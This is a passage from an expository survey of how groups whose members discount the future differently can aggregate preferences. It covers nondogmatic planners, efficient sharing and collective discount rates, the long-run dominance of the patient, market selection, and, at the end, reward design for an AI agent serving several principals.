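The proposals so far take the members' views on discounting as fixed. Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, instead considers planners who accept that their views on how to value the future may change. These planners still recommend different theories of social welfare, but they all agree on the long-run discount rate.

For example, one planner has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and another has 0.8, and each expects a 10 percent chance of adopting the other's factor by the next day. Each values a stream of utility as today's utility plus their current factor times the expected value of the rest, judged by whichever factor they hold tomorrow.

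| Days from now | Next day's factor, planner who starts at 0.5 | Next day's factor, planner who starts at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Very distant | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The weight a planner gives the distant future depends on a long sequence of possible views, so the planner's starting view matters less the further ahead the planner looks. If the chance of changing one's mind is only 1 percent a day, both planners have a long-run discount factor of 0.79, close to that of the more patient view. This resembles Weitzman's result that the lowest discount rate dominates in the long run.

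*Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (2022) finds that when planners accept that they might change their views once every 40 years, the range of carbon costs they recommend shrinks by a factor of five, even though they may still disagree about every contested aspect of time preference.

However, agreement about the long run does not make either planner consistent. In the example, today's impatient planner gives the patient view a 10 percent weight when ranking tomorrow's options. If the planner still holds the impatient view tomorrow, they will rank the same options by that view and may abandon the plan. The argument also does not apply to people who are certain of their views. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, accept that some ethical disagreements about discounting will persist, and propose combining the competing theories instead.

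### What each proposal gives up

| Proposal | Ranks every pair of plans | Keeps its plans | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity across generations | Yes | Yes | May overrule everyone now alive |
| Agreement across all rates | No | Yes, where it gives a ranking | No answer when members disagree |
| Worst case across rates | Yes | No | The group may reverse itself |
| One common rate | Yes | Yes | Members' own patience has no influence |
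| Consensus Pareto | Yes | Yes | Blocks some trades that members want, and still uses one member's factor |
| Nondogmatic planners | Yes | Not in general | Agreement only about the distant future |

Counting later generations seems the most defensible choice for public projects that mainly affect people not yet born, because their agreement matters as well as that of the living. It is much less attractive for a household or a partnership, whose members are the only people affected and can reasonably ask why a planner should refuse them something they all want.

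## Efficient sharing among people who discount differently

Constantine and Patience have less to argue about when they share food than when they share a park, because Constantine can eat more now and Patience more later. Gollier and Zeckhauser work out how a group whose members discount at different rates should divide a total at each date, and how the group as a whole then discounts its income. They find that the collective discount rate usually falls with the horizon, but this does not imply that the group will abandon its plans.

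### The efficient division

Suppose the group receives a total z(t) at each date t, which its members must divide and consume at once. Member i has discount rate rᵢ, welfare weight wᵢ and a concave utility function uᵢ, so every efficient division maximises some weighted sum of lifetime utilities,

w₁∫e^(−r₁t)u₁(c₁(t))dt + … + wₙ∫e^(−rₙt)uₙ(cₙ(t))dt,

where the members' shares must add up to z(t) at every date.

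What the members consume on one day affects neither the total nor anyone's enjoyment on another day, so the group can solve each day's problem separately. At the best division, an extra unit has the same weighted value whoever gets it:

wᵢe^(−rᵢt)uᵢ′(cᵢ) = p(t) for every member i.

If the left side were higher for Patience than for Constantine, the group could raise the sum by moving a little consumption from Constantine to Patience. The number p(t) is how much the group, at the start, values an extra unit of consumption at date t. The collective discount rate R(t) is the rate at which p(t) would fall if total consumption stayed the same.

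For example, suppose Constantine and Patience have 100 units to divide every day, equal weights and logarithmic utility, so that an extra unit adds 1/c to the utility of someone who consumes c. On day t they should split the total in the proportion 0.5ᵗ to 0.8ᵗ. Each gets 50 units today. Tomorrow Constantine gets 38 and Patience 62, and ten days from now Constantine gets less than 1. The value of an extra unit falls at the same rate as it did when the household added up utilities from a common stream, but with other utility functions the two cases differ.

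### Tolerance for consumption fluctuations

How far members should move their consumption around depends on how much they mind uneven consumption. Gollier and Zeckhauser measure this by a member's tolerance for consumption fluctuations,

Tᵢ = −uᵢ′/uᵢ″.

Tolerance is high when the utility function is nearly straight, because the member then loses little by consuming a lot on one day and a little on another. If an extra unit of consumption adds c^(−γ) to utility, tolerance is c/γ, so a member with a higher γ wants smoother consumption. Logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1, where tolerance equals consumption.

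The measure of tolerance comes from the economist Robert Wilson's 1968 theory of syndicates, in which partners share a risky payoff and the more tolerant partners should bear more of the risk. In the same way, if the total for a group of two rises by a dollar on some date and the members have tolerances of 3 and 1, the first should get 75 cents.

The collective discount rate follows from the condition for an efficient division. Take the logarithm of both sides and see how they change with time when the total is constant. If ċᵢ is the speed at which member i's consumption rises, the result is rᵢ + ċᵢ/Tᵢ = R, or

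ċᵢ = Tᵢ(R − rᵢ).

Members who are more patient than the group have rising consumption, and members who are less patient have falling consumption. Since the total is constant, these changes must cancel out, which is possible only if

R = (r₁T₁ + … + rₙTₙ)/(T₁ + … + Tₙ).

The collective rate is therefore the average of the members' rates, weighted by their tolerances. Tolerance matters because the group's attitude to moving income between dates should reflect the members whose consumption will change. Gollier and Zeckhauser illustrate this with a patient member who has no tolerance and insists on constant consumption. The other member absorbs every change in total consumption, so the group discounts at that member's higher rate.

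### Why the rate falls with the horizon

As time passes, consumption shifts from impatient members to patient ones. If people become more tolerant when they consume more, the patient members' weights in the average grow and the collective rate falls. One can see this by differentiating the formula for R while the total stays constant. The rate falls at the speed

[T₁T₁′(r₁ − R)² + … + TₙTₙ′(rₙ − R)²]/(T₁ + … + Tₙ),

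where Tᵢ′ is the increase in member i's tolerance from an extra unit of consumption. Squares are never negative, so the direction depends only on the signs of the Tᵢ′. This is Gollier and Zeckhauser's Proposition 5. The result does not require patient people to be more tolerant than impatient people to begin with. With logarithmic utility every Tᵢ′ is 1, and the speed is the variance of the members' rates, as Wei found for common streams.

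Economists usually assume that tolerance rises with consumption, which for choices under risk means that richer people will take larger gambles. If tolerance falls as consumption rises, as with quadratic utility, the patient members lose influence as their consumption grows, and the collective discount rate rises with the horizon rather than falling.

If tolerance is constant, so is the collective rate, and the group can discount its total consumption at a compromise between its members' rates. This does not contradict the dictator theorem, because the members no longer all have the same consumption stream. But constant tolerance also means that an impatient member's consumption falls by the same amount every year and eventually becomes negative. Gollier and Zeckhauser exclude such cases by assuming that an extra unit becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero.

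### Two people and a population

In one of their examples, two members have discount rates of 5 and 20 percent a year. Each member's utility is c^0.9, which is nearly linear and corresponds to γ = 0.1. The members' welfare weights are proportional to their discount rates, so a permanent gain in utility counts equally for both. The table gives the collective rate in this example and in two variants with a higher γ.

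| Years from now | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 14.8% | 12.7% |
| 9.24 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 11 | 6.0% | 11.5% | 12.4% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 11.9% |

With γ = 0.1, neither member minds much if their consumption is high in some years and almost zero in others. The impatient member consumes 97 percent of the total in year 7 but only 7 percent in year 11. They consume equal amounts when 0.20e^(−0.20t) equals 0.05e^(−0.05t), which happens after ln(20/5)/(0.20 − 0.05), or about 9.24 years. A project that moves income from year 3 to year 4 therefore affects mainly the impatient member, and the group should require a return of about 20 percent on it, but only 5 percent on a project that moves income from year 30 to year 31.

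Gollier and Zeckhauser compare this step with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The resemblance is loose because this group keeps its high rate for nine years, not just for the first period.

Their other example is a large population in which discount rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean μ of 5 percent, so many people have low rates and a few have very high ones. Everyone has γ = 2, and a member with rate r has a welfare weight proportional to r^h, where h is set to 1. The condition for efficiency then makes this member's consumption proportional to r^(h/γ)e^(−rt/γ). After multiplying by the number of people who have each rate, one finds that the population's consumption is spread across discount rates in a gamma distribution, the shape that Weitzman fitted to his survey. Because everyone has the same γ, tolerance is proportional to consumption, and the mean of this distribution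 is the collective rate:

R(t) = (h + γ)/(t + γ/μ) = 3/(t + 40).

The last three columns of the table show what members with different discount rates consume, as a multiple of average consumption.

| Years from now | Collective rate | Member at 1% | Member at 5% | Member at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 5.0% | 0.84 | 1.26 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 2.1% | 2.00 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

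The collective rate starts above the mean of 5 percent because impatient people consume the most at first. Each member's consumption rises until the collective rate falls to that member's own rate, then declines. Consumption therefore peaks in year 20 for the member with a 5 percent rate and falls from the start for anyone with a rate above 7.5 percent. A unit of income a century away counts for (1 + 100/40)^(−3), or 2.3 percent, of an immediate unit, compared with 0.7 percent at a constant 5 percent rate.

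*Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2003), an earlier version of the work, concludes from this example that the efficient rate should be around 7.5 percent for the short term and approach zero for the distant future. These figures hold only if income per person never grows. The paper also shows that growth raises the interest rate by the yearly increase in income divided by the group's tolerance. With γ = 2 and growth of 1 percent a year, this adds 2 percentage points at every horizon, so the rate for the distant future approaches 2 percent.

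Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that interest rates can also fall with the horizon when everybody is equally patient, if income grows steadily and members have different values of γ. Members with a low γ take a growing share of the rising total, so the group becomes less concerned with smoothing its consumption. A falling curve of market rates is therefore weak evidence that people differ in patience.

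### Richer groups can be more patient

In both examples the collective rate is the same whether the group is rich or poor. Proposition 6 gives the condition under which this holds for every mix of discount rates and welfare weights. Each member's tolerance must either rise linearly with consumption or stay constant, with the same slope for everyone. Members who share the same γ meet this condition.

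When members' tolerances have different slopes, extra income goes mainly to the members with steeper slopes. Suppose a patient member discounts at 5 percent and has logarithmic utility, an impatient member discounts at 20 percent and has γ = 10, and their welfare weights are equal. If they have 1 unit to divide at the start, the patient member should get 0.16 and the impatient member 0.84, and the collective rate is 10 percent. If they have 2 units, each should get 1, and the collective rate is only 6.4 percent. More generally, by Proposition 7, a richer group discounts less when tolerances are linear and rise faster for more patient members.

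This could help explain why wealthier economies seem more patient, even if no individual's patience depends on wealth. The explanation works only if patient people also tolerate fluctuations better, which the model assumes. Gollier and Zeckhauser acknowledge that patience may instead make an economy wealthy.

### A falling rate without a reversal

In the large population, the collective rate for the year that begins 20 years from now is about 5 percent. The group therefore plans to accept a project that will cost 100 units in year 20 and return 106 a year later. By year 20, patient members will consume a larger share than they do today. If everyone keeps what they own and pays what they owe, the rate will still be 5 percent then, and the group will go ahead.

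The outcome changes if a planner restores the original welfare weights in year 20. The population then divides its income as it did at the start, the rate rises back to 7.5 percent, and the project no longer seems worthwhile. The group reverses its decision because of the redistribution. Gollier and Zeckhauser stated in 2003 that a representative member's hyperbolic discounting "in no way implies that the group faces a time consistency problem". They explained that the division of future consumption remains efficient but corresponds to a different set of weights.

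*Temptation and self-control for the impure benevolent planner* (Hayashi, Kiguchi and Takeoka, 2023) describes how a redistribution might come about when two people with logarithmic utility divide a fixed total every period. For Constantine and Patience, the original plan assigns Constantine 38 of tomorrow's 100 units, but a planner who maximises the equally weighted sum of their utilities again tomorrow will assign him 50. Hayashi and colleagues see this change as a temptation for planners who care about distribution. If most people are impatient, the efficient plan eventually leaves the majority with very little, and they may object to it.

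The plan also needs some commitment from the members. Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that everyone can commit to a consumption plan at the start, because their model allows for members whose own discount rates fall with the horizon. Members with constant rates will not want to revise their plans, but they still have to honor them. If the food cannot be stored, Constantine can get extra early only by borrowing from Patience, and after eating it would gain by refusing to repay. Members can therefore be relied on to carry out the plan only where contracts are enforceable.

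### What property can and cannot do

Private property can replace the planner when a group owns a stock that it can draw down over time. Millner and Heal prove this for members with logarithmic utility. If each member receives a share of the stock proportional to their welfare weight divided by their discount rate, and manages that share alone, everyone consumes exactly what a consistent planner would give them. Conversely, every initial division of the stock matches some set of welfare weights.

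Suppose two members with equal weights and discount rates of 5 and 20 percent own 100 units that earn no interest. The patient member should get 80 units and the impatient member 20. If each continuously consumes their remaining units at an annual rate equal to their discount rate, both start by consuming 4 units a year. After ten years, the patient member has 48.5 units left and the impatient member has 2.7.

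A planner who insists on equal weights at every date will dislike this outcome, but may do better by dividing the stock among the members than by keeping control of it. A planner who keeps control, and expects later planners to do the same, gives the members equal amounts and uses up the stock at 8 percent a year. After ten years 45 units remain, compared with 51 under private ownership. Millner and Heal show that private ownership is better at every date, even by the planner's own standard. In this example the larger stock makes up for the unequal shares.

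However, the planner must not redistribute the property. In year 10 the patient member owns 95 percent of what is left, and a planner with equal weights would want to bring that share back to 80 percent. Millner and Heal point out that if planners can seize and redistribute property at every date, the outcome is the same as if they had never given up control.

Some things cannot be divided in this way. Pakhnin contrasts a village meadow, which the villagers can split into plots, with a fishing ground, where the fish move freely. On the meadow, patient villagers can save the grass on their own plots for later. The village could issue tradable fishing quotas, but it would first have to agree on the total catch, and villagers who discount differently disagree about how large that should be. Property rights do not resolve this disagreement over a shared good, so a village that weighs its members'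 interests afresh each year can reverse its plans.

### Saving together

Gollier and Zeckhauser take the group's income as given. A group that saves can also change how much it has to share later, which might seem to affect whether its choices are consistent over time. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* examines a group whose members pool their capital and decide in each period how much to consume, how to divide it and how much to invest.

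In the model, a plan is a set of promises about how much utility each member will get from tomorrow on. Tomorrow's planner will choose to keep these promises if it has updated the members' weights by the same rule as Millner and Heal's consistent planner. Here, however, the rule comes from solving the problem of how to save and share efficiently rather than from a requirement of consistency.

When all members have the same γ and no minimum level of consumption, the group's discount function is

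D(t) = (a₁δ₁^(t/γ) + … + aₙδₙ^(t/γ))^γ,

where aᵢ is member i's share of consumption at the start. For Constantine and Patience with equal shares and γ = 1, the discount factor is 0.65 for the first day and 0.685 for the second, as before. With γ = 2 the factors are 0.641 and 0.659. The increase is smaller because people who want smoother consumption shift less of it between dates.

The paper proves that the resulting ranking is neither stationary nor time invariant, but is time consistent. This supports reading Gollier and Zeckhauser's result as about a falling discount rate rather than reversals, since consistency survives when the group chooses its own totals. The proof is a weaker test of whether a real group would keep to its plan. It values later outcomes by dividing the original discount function by its value at the new date, which assumes that the group still uses its updated weights.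 Consistency follows immediately from that assumption, and the model does not cover whether members would later demand new weights.

The paper also considers a planner who must keep the weights fixed. If this planner promises every member the same future utility, it discounts at the average of the members' factors. The planner is then consistent, but it may overrule a unanimous preference. The paper exempts groups whose members have equal weights, which appears to be a mistake. If Constantine and Patience have equal weights and each get half of everything, a planner with a factor of 0.65 would still refuse a small version of the three-date change that both want.

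## How the most patient member comes to dominate

Economists often say that the most patient member of a group wins in the long run. They may mean that the group's discount rate for the distant future approaches that member's rate, that the member's welfare weight in a consistent plan approaches 100 percent, or that the member ends up with nearly all the consumption or capital. These claims rest on different assumptions, and one can be true of a group when the others are not.

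The claim about the discount rate requires the fewest assumptions, because it describes only how the group values distant utility today. A household that adds up utilities afresh every morning discounts the distant future almost as lightly as Patience does, but Constantine still has half the weight every morning. *Equilibrium Singular Dividend Control with Regime Switching and Bankruptcy under Non-Exponential Discounting* (2026) models a similar case, a firm with two groups of shareholders who discount at different rates and managers who weight each group by the proportion of shares it owns. The firm's discount rate falls towards the patient group's rate as the horizon lengthens, but the patient group's weight does not change. The firm's behavior changes when the patient group is given more weight. In the paper's example, this roughly doubles the cash reserve that the firm builds up before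 it pays dividends.

The welfare weights shift only if the planner sticks to its plans. A shift in consumption or capital also requires members to have private streams, since nobody can own a growing share of a park that everyone uses equally.

### How fast the welfare weights shift

A consistent planner multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period. If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, the ratio of Patience's weight to Constantine's after t days is

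(0.8/0.5)ᵗ = 1.6ᵗ.

Patience's share of the total weight therefore rises to 62 percent after one day, 91 percent after five and 99 percent after ten.

With more realistic discount rates the shift takes much longer. For annual rates of 1 and 3 percent, the ratio after t years is e^(0.02t). After a century it is 7.4, which gives the patient member 88 percent of the weight. Rates of 11 and 13 percent would produce the same result, because only the gap between the rates matters. If the gap is a tenth of a percentage point, the patient member has 52 percent of the weight after a century and needs about 4,600 years to reach 99 percent.

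The starting weights affect how soon the most patient member dominates, but not whether it happens. If two members discount the future at 1 and 3 percent a year, and the more patient one starts with 1 percent of the weight, that member has half the weight after 230 years and 99 percent after another 230.

### How fast consumption shifts

When members divide a total at each date, their consumption follows the weights at a speed that depends on γ, which is higher for people who want smoother consumption. If both members have the same γ, the ratio of their consumption in an efficient plan is the ratio of their current weights raised to the power 1/γ. The table shows the patient member's share of consumption when the annual discount rates are 1 and 3 percent and the weights start equal.

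| Years from now | γ = 1 (same as share of weight) | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73% | 62% | 55% |
| 100 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| 200 | 98% | 88% | 69% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 88% |

A higher γ, which means more risk aversion in choices under risk, slows the shift in proportion. Someone with a high γ suffers badly when consumption is very low, so a planner leaves them a good deal to consume even when giving them little weight. After a century, an impatient member with γ = 5 has 12 percent of the weight but still gets 40 percent of the consumption.

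In some cases the impatient member's consumption never approaches zero. Gollier and Zeckhauser describe two people who each need a minimum amount and do not mind how unevenly any surplus is spread over time. The efficient plan gives the whole surplus to the impatient person until a certain date and to the patient person after that. The patient person's weight still approaches 100 percent, but the impatient person always gets the minimum.

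### Ramsey's two classes

Frank Ramsey applied this reasoning to a whole economy on the last page of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey 1928). He imagined families that live forever, each with its own constant discount rate. Each family needs a minimum income to survive, and a higher income gives it the maximum possible utility, which Ramsey called bliss. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate gains by saving, so its spending grows until it reaches bliss. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate runs down its wealth and borrows until it can barely survive. The economy can therefore be in equilibrium only with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

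Ramsey's thrifty class may contain many families, because they stop accumulating once they reach bliss. Without such a ceiling, they would keep saving, and because extra capital earns less and less, the interest rate would fall until only the most patient family still wanted to hold capital.

In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version of the conjecture for households that earn wages and cannot borrow. According to *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013), Becker's economy has only one constant equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the interest rate after depreciation equals the most patient household's discount rate. That household owns all the capital, and each of the others consumes exactly its wages.

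The most patient household can own all the capital without consuming everything. Suppose two households supply equal amounts of labor, a third of the economy's income goes to capital and two thirds to wages, and capital does not wear out. The impatient household then consumes its wages, a third of total consumption, forever. The ban on borrowing protects it by preventing it from selling its future wages. Mitra and Sorger contrast this with Truman Bewley's 1982 result that, in an economy without borrowing limits, everyone but the most patient households eventually consumes nothing.

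Becker's theorem describes a state in which nothing changes, but it does not establish whether an economy would ever reach that state. When time is divided into separate periods, the economy may not. Later researchers found equilibria that cycle or behave chaotically, and one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* gives an example of a cycle that persists even when households can borrow against two periods of future wages. Mitra and Sorger prove that when time is continuous, as Ramsey himself had treated it, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, and the economy then converges to Becker's constant state.

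### Patience and accurate beliefs

In these models everyone knows the future. When outcomes are uncertain, people also gain or lose by betting against each other, and a patient person with poor judgment may lose everything. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) summarises their 2006 theorem about such bets. The theorem applies to every Pareto-optimal allocation when the total to be shared stays within fixed limits, so it also covers markets in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome at every date.

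In an efficient allocation, differences in belief shift consumption between traders much as differences in patience do. Each day, a trader's weight is in effect multiplied by their discount factor and by the probability they had assigned to what happened that day. Traders who thought rain likely bought more claims that pay out if it rains, so a wet day shifts consumption towards them. If all traders are equally patient, their weights change exactly as the probabilities of rival hypotheses do under Bayes' rule.

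Over many days, the outcome depends on each trader's survival index,

sᵢ = ln δᵢ − Iᵢ,

where δᵢ is trader i's discount factor and Iᵢ measures the error in the trader's beliefs. If outcome k has the true probability p(k) and trader i gives it pᵢ(k), then

Iᵢ = Σ p(k) ln[p(k)/pᵢ(k)],

summed over all outcomes. This quantity, known as relative entropy, is zero when the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Blume and Easley prove that anyone whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their consumption tends to zero.

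For example, suppose it rains on 70 percent of days, independently of the weather before, and three traders hold the following beliefs.

| Trader | Daily discount factor | Believed chance of rain | Error in beliefs | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.95 | 70% | 0 | −0.051 |
| Patient and slightly wrong | 0.98 | 60% | 0.022 | −0.042 |
| Patient and badly wrong | 0.98 | 50% | 0.082 | −0.102 |

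If only the informed and the badly wrong trader take part, the informed one survives despite being less patient. Over seven wet days and three dry ones, the informed trader's weight is multiplied by 0.95¹⁰ × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ and the other's by 0.98¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰. If the two start with equal weights, the informed trader has 63 percent of the total weight after these ten days, and 99 percent after a hundred days with the same proportion of wet days.

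The result changes if the slightly wrong trader joins, because this trader's patience more than makes up for the error. Everyone else's share of wealth shrinks toward zero, and market prices come to imply a 60 percent chance of rain. A market can settle on the wrong odds even though one trader knew the right ones from the beginning.

When all traders are equally patient, only accuracy matters. Blume and Easley credit Alvaro Sandroni with showing this in 2000 for an economy where people trade shares in productive assets. If some traders there have correct expectations, every survivor with the same discount factor must have them too. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) uses the same measure of error, relative entropy, to compare traders who follow different learning methods. If one trader's bets have a lower relative entropy than everyone else's, that trader's share of the wealth approaches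 100 percent.

A trader who ties with others for the highest index may not survive. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley 2006) shows that consumption can swing between the tied traders forever, with one and then another getting nearly everything. With four or more possible outcomes a day, a well-informed but less patient trader can tie for the highest index and still vanish. This can happen when the more patient traders err in enough different directions that, whichever outcomes happen to come up unusually often, one of them has bet more heavily on those outcomes than the well-informed trader has.

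*Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) finds that an investor whose share of consumption falls to zero can still help determine the value of very long-dated bonds. The investor's optimistic and pessimistic errors both contribute to this decline, but they partly cancel out in the valuation of distant payments. Long-term interest rates can therefore depend on the views of investors other than the one who eventually owns nearly everything.

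### Growth can favor the impatient

The survival index omits γ because Blume and Easley assume that the total stays within limits. If consumption grows without end, people with a high γ want to enjoy more of the growth early, since an extra unit will mean little to them once they are rich. They behave as if they were impatient. With correct beliefs and steady growth at rate g, the member who eventually consumes nearly everything is the one with the lowest value of

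rᵢ + γᵢg,

where rᵢ is the member's discount rate.

Suppose one member has a discount rate of 1 percent and γ = 4, and another has a discount rate of 3 percent and γ = 1. If the total grows by 1 percent a year, the patient member's sum is 1 + 4 = 5 percent and the impatient member's is 3 + 1 = 4 percent, so the impatient member comes to dominate. The patient member's consumption still grows by 0.75 percent a year in the long run, but its share of the total tends to zero. The patient member would dominate if the total grew by less than two thirds of a percent a year.

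Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, combines patience, risk aversion and accuracy of beliefs in one index of this kind for investors who disagree about the economy's growth rate. The investor with the lowest index survives. Even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs dominate. Yan also finds that when investors differ only in their beliefs, the market eliminates the mistaken ones "excessively" slowly. The theorems therefore don't reliably predict who will be rich within any period that people plan for.

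### What prevents dominance

The patient member's lead keeps growing because the gap in discount rates stays the same however rich or poor the members become. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey dropped this assumption in 1984. According to *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2011), they found that several members can coexist in a stable state if people discount the future less as they become poorer. Larry Epstein studied related preferences in 1987.

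As a simplified example, suppose a member's annual discount rate rises steadily by 4 percentage points as their share of total consumption goes from zero to 100 percent. One member's rate starts at 1 percent and the other's at 2 percent. Both rates equal 3.5 percent when the less patient member gets 37.5 percent of the total, and the shares then stay constant. If the less patient member's rate started at 6 percent, it would remain higher than the patient member's even when the less patient member consumed nothing, so the patient member would again end up with everything.

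It is doubtful that people behave like this. Gollier and Zeckhauser mention that wealthier economies often appear more patient. If wealth itself makes people patient, the gap in patience between members widens as the most patient member gets richer, and that member comes to dominate sooner.

Borovička shows that a similar balance can arise without assuming that wealth affects patience. The investors differ only in their beliefs. They have identical preferences, in which dislike of risk is separate from willingness to postpone consumption. As one investor gains wealth, prices change, and so does the amount each wants to save. Both can survive under a wide range of plausible preferences. In other cases only one survives, and it may be either.

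Skills can also make up for impatience. *Heterogeneous time preferences* (Darreau and Pigalle, 1997) gives a numerical example with two dynasties, Alice's with a discount rate of 6 percent and Bob's with 7 percent. Bob's family is better at turning time and money into skills. Alice saves 13 percent of her income and owns five times as much physical capital as Bob, who saves 3 percent and has about 60 percent more human capital. Their consumption is almost equal and grows at the same rate, about 3.1 percent a year. This requires the talent of Bob's family to offset his impatience exactly. With slightly less talent, Bob's consumption would grow more slowly than Alice's.

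Death limits the most patient member's dominance more reliably if people do not leave inheritances. Just before his passage on the two classes, Ramsey considered people who start their working lives without capital and use up their savings before they die. People whose discount rate is below the interest rate save when young, while those whose discount rate is above it borrow and repay later. Because people of all ages are alive at once, each type as a whole holds a constant amount of capital or debt, and no type takes over. With discount rates of 1 and 3 percent, a patient person's weight grows from 50 to 73 percent over 50 years, and the next generation starts again with equal weights.

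New members can have a similar effect even when nobody dies. In Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, people who live forever keep joining an economy without bringing any capital. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient people own all the capital or somewhat less patient people own some too. Newcomers who need capital can keep the interest rate above the most patient members' discount rate, so others also find it worthwhile to save.

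Under a progressive tax on capital income, too, a household keeps its wealth constant when its after-tax return equals its discount rate. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a household with a discount rate of 3 percent stops accumulating when its marginal tax rate reaches 40 percent, and one with a discount rate of 4 percent stops at 20 percent. Both can therefore own capital permanently. A flat tax would not achieve this because it leaves everyone with the same after-tax return.

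If people cannot bet on everything they disagree about, the market may reward a trader whose beliefs are wrong. Blume and Easley's survey gives an example with two equally patient traders who buy an asset that always doubles their money. One of them wrongly believes the asset will triple their money and therefore saves more. They cannot bet on this disagreement, and over nine periods the realistic trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to 2.5 percent. The optimist's mistake has the same effect as greater patience, because wealth goes to whoever saves most. The survey also cites an example by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay in which the market drives out a trader who is both patient and right. Coury and Sciubba (2006), in *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets*, find that a range of beliefs can survive in such markets regardless of the traders' discount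 factors.

Patient people can accumulate wealth only if they can keep what they save. Borissov and Pakhnin (2016) show in *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources* that when people privately own an exhaustible resource, the economy's long-run growth rate depends on the discount factor of its most patient members. The outcome is very different if everyone can take as much as they like from a shared stock.

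In the previous section's example, the patient member never comes to dominate if both members draw on a common stock and each takes a constant fraction of whatever is left. The members have discount rates of 5 and 20 percent and logarithmic utility, and the stock starts at 100 units and earns no interest. Each member's best fraction per year equals that member's own discount rate. The other member's consumption does not change this fraction, because it shrinks the future stock by the same percentage however much one leaves. The impatient member therefore takes four times as much as the patient one at every date, and the stock shrinks by 25 percent a year. After ten years only 8 units remain, compared with 37 if each member had privately owned half of the stock.

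### Whether dominance is unfair

It is only sometimes true that the impatient member has already had their share, which is a common defense of the patient member's dominance. In the earlier example, Constantine and Patience divide 100 units a day. Assuming logarithmic utility, the table compares what Constantine consumes under equal starting weights with what Constantine would consume if each owned 50 units of every day's total and they could trade freely.

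| Day | Constantine's units with equal starting weights | Constantine's units after trading from equal ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 71 |
| 1 | 38 | 61 |
| 2 | 28 | 49 |
| 5 | 9 | 19 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |

With equal starting weights, Constantine gets no more than Patience on the first day and less on every later day. Constantine gets no extra consumption early in return for giving up later consumption, and would rather have Patience's stream. The equal weights favor Patience, even though they look fair, because a lasting gain in utility is worth two and a half times as much to Patience as to Constantine.

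If the members instead trade from equal ownership, Constantine starts with 2.5 times Patience's weight and gets a larger share for the first two days. Like Ada with her inheritance, Constantine could have had the patient member's stream but chose this one. So although Patience still ends up with almost everything, Constantine has little ground for complaint on day 10. Whether a plan is objectionable therefore depends on whether its starting terms were fair, not on dominance alone.

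This defense does not easily apply to a shared outcome such as a park, where Constantine's weight shrinks even if Constantine has received nothing in exchange. The household could compensate Constantine with money or more influence over early decisions, but the updating rule does not require compensation.

The defense is also weak when one person is paid and another bears the loss. In Ramsey's model, improvident families live forever, but real families consist of successive generations. If parents borrow against their descendants' wages, the descendants live at subsistence to repay spending they never enjoyed. Becker's ban on borrowing prevents this, which is a reason to prefer it even though it stops some trades the parents would want to make.

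Constantine gets the early consumption that the trade promised, whereas a trader who loses because he misjudged the chance of rain has paid for bets that were worth less than he thought. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank financial systems when traders disagree, and considers restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs. Such restrictions are easier to justify as protection against mistaken bets than against impatience, unless the impatient person will later regret the choice.

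## Why one agent serving several principals needs a reward that depends on history

An artificial agent that acts for several people faces the household's problem, but its designer has to settle it in advance by specifying what the agent will maximise. Designers usually do this with a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step for what it has just done. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that no reward of this kind can combine the wishes of principals with different discount factors while meeting a few plausible conditions. The paper also shows that a small amount of memory solves the problem.

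### Markov decision processes

The standard model for such an agent is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so it makes no difference how the agent reached the state. Skalse and Abate (2025) define the other standard terms in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

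- A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may take account of everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy looks only at the current state.
- The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.
- An optimal policy has the highest value from every state.

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, give an example of a non-Markovian reward, which the agent earns for serving dessert only if the main course came first. If the state records only what is on the table now, the agent cannot tell whether it has earned this reward.

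When there is one principal, or when all principals share a discount factor, some stationary policy is optimal. The agent can therefore choose the best action from the current state alone, without knowing the date.

### The agent that never starts work

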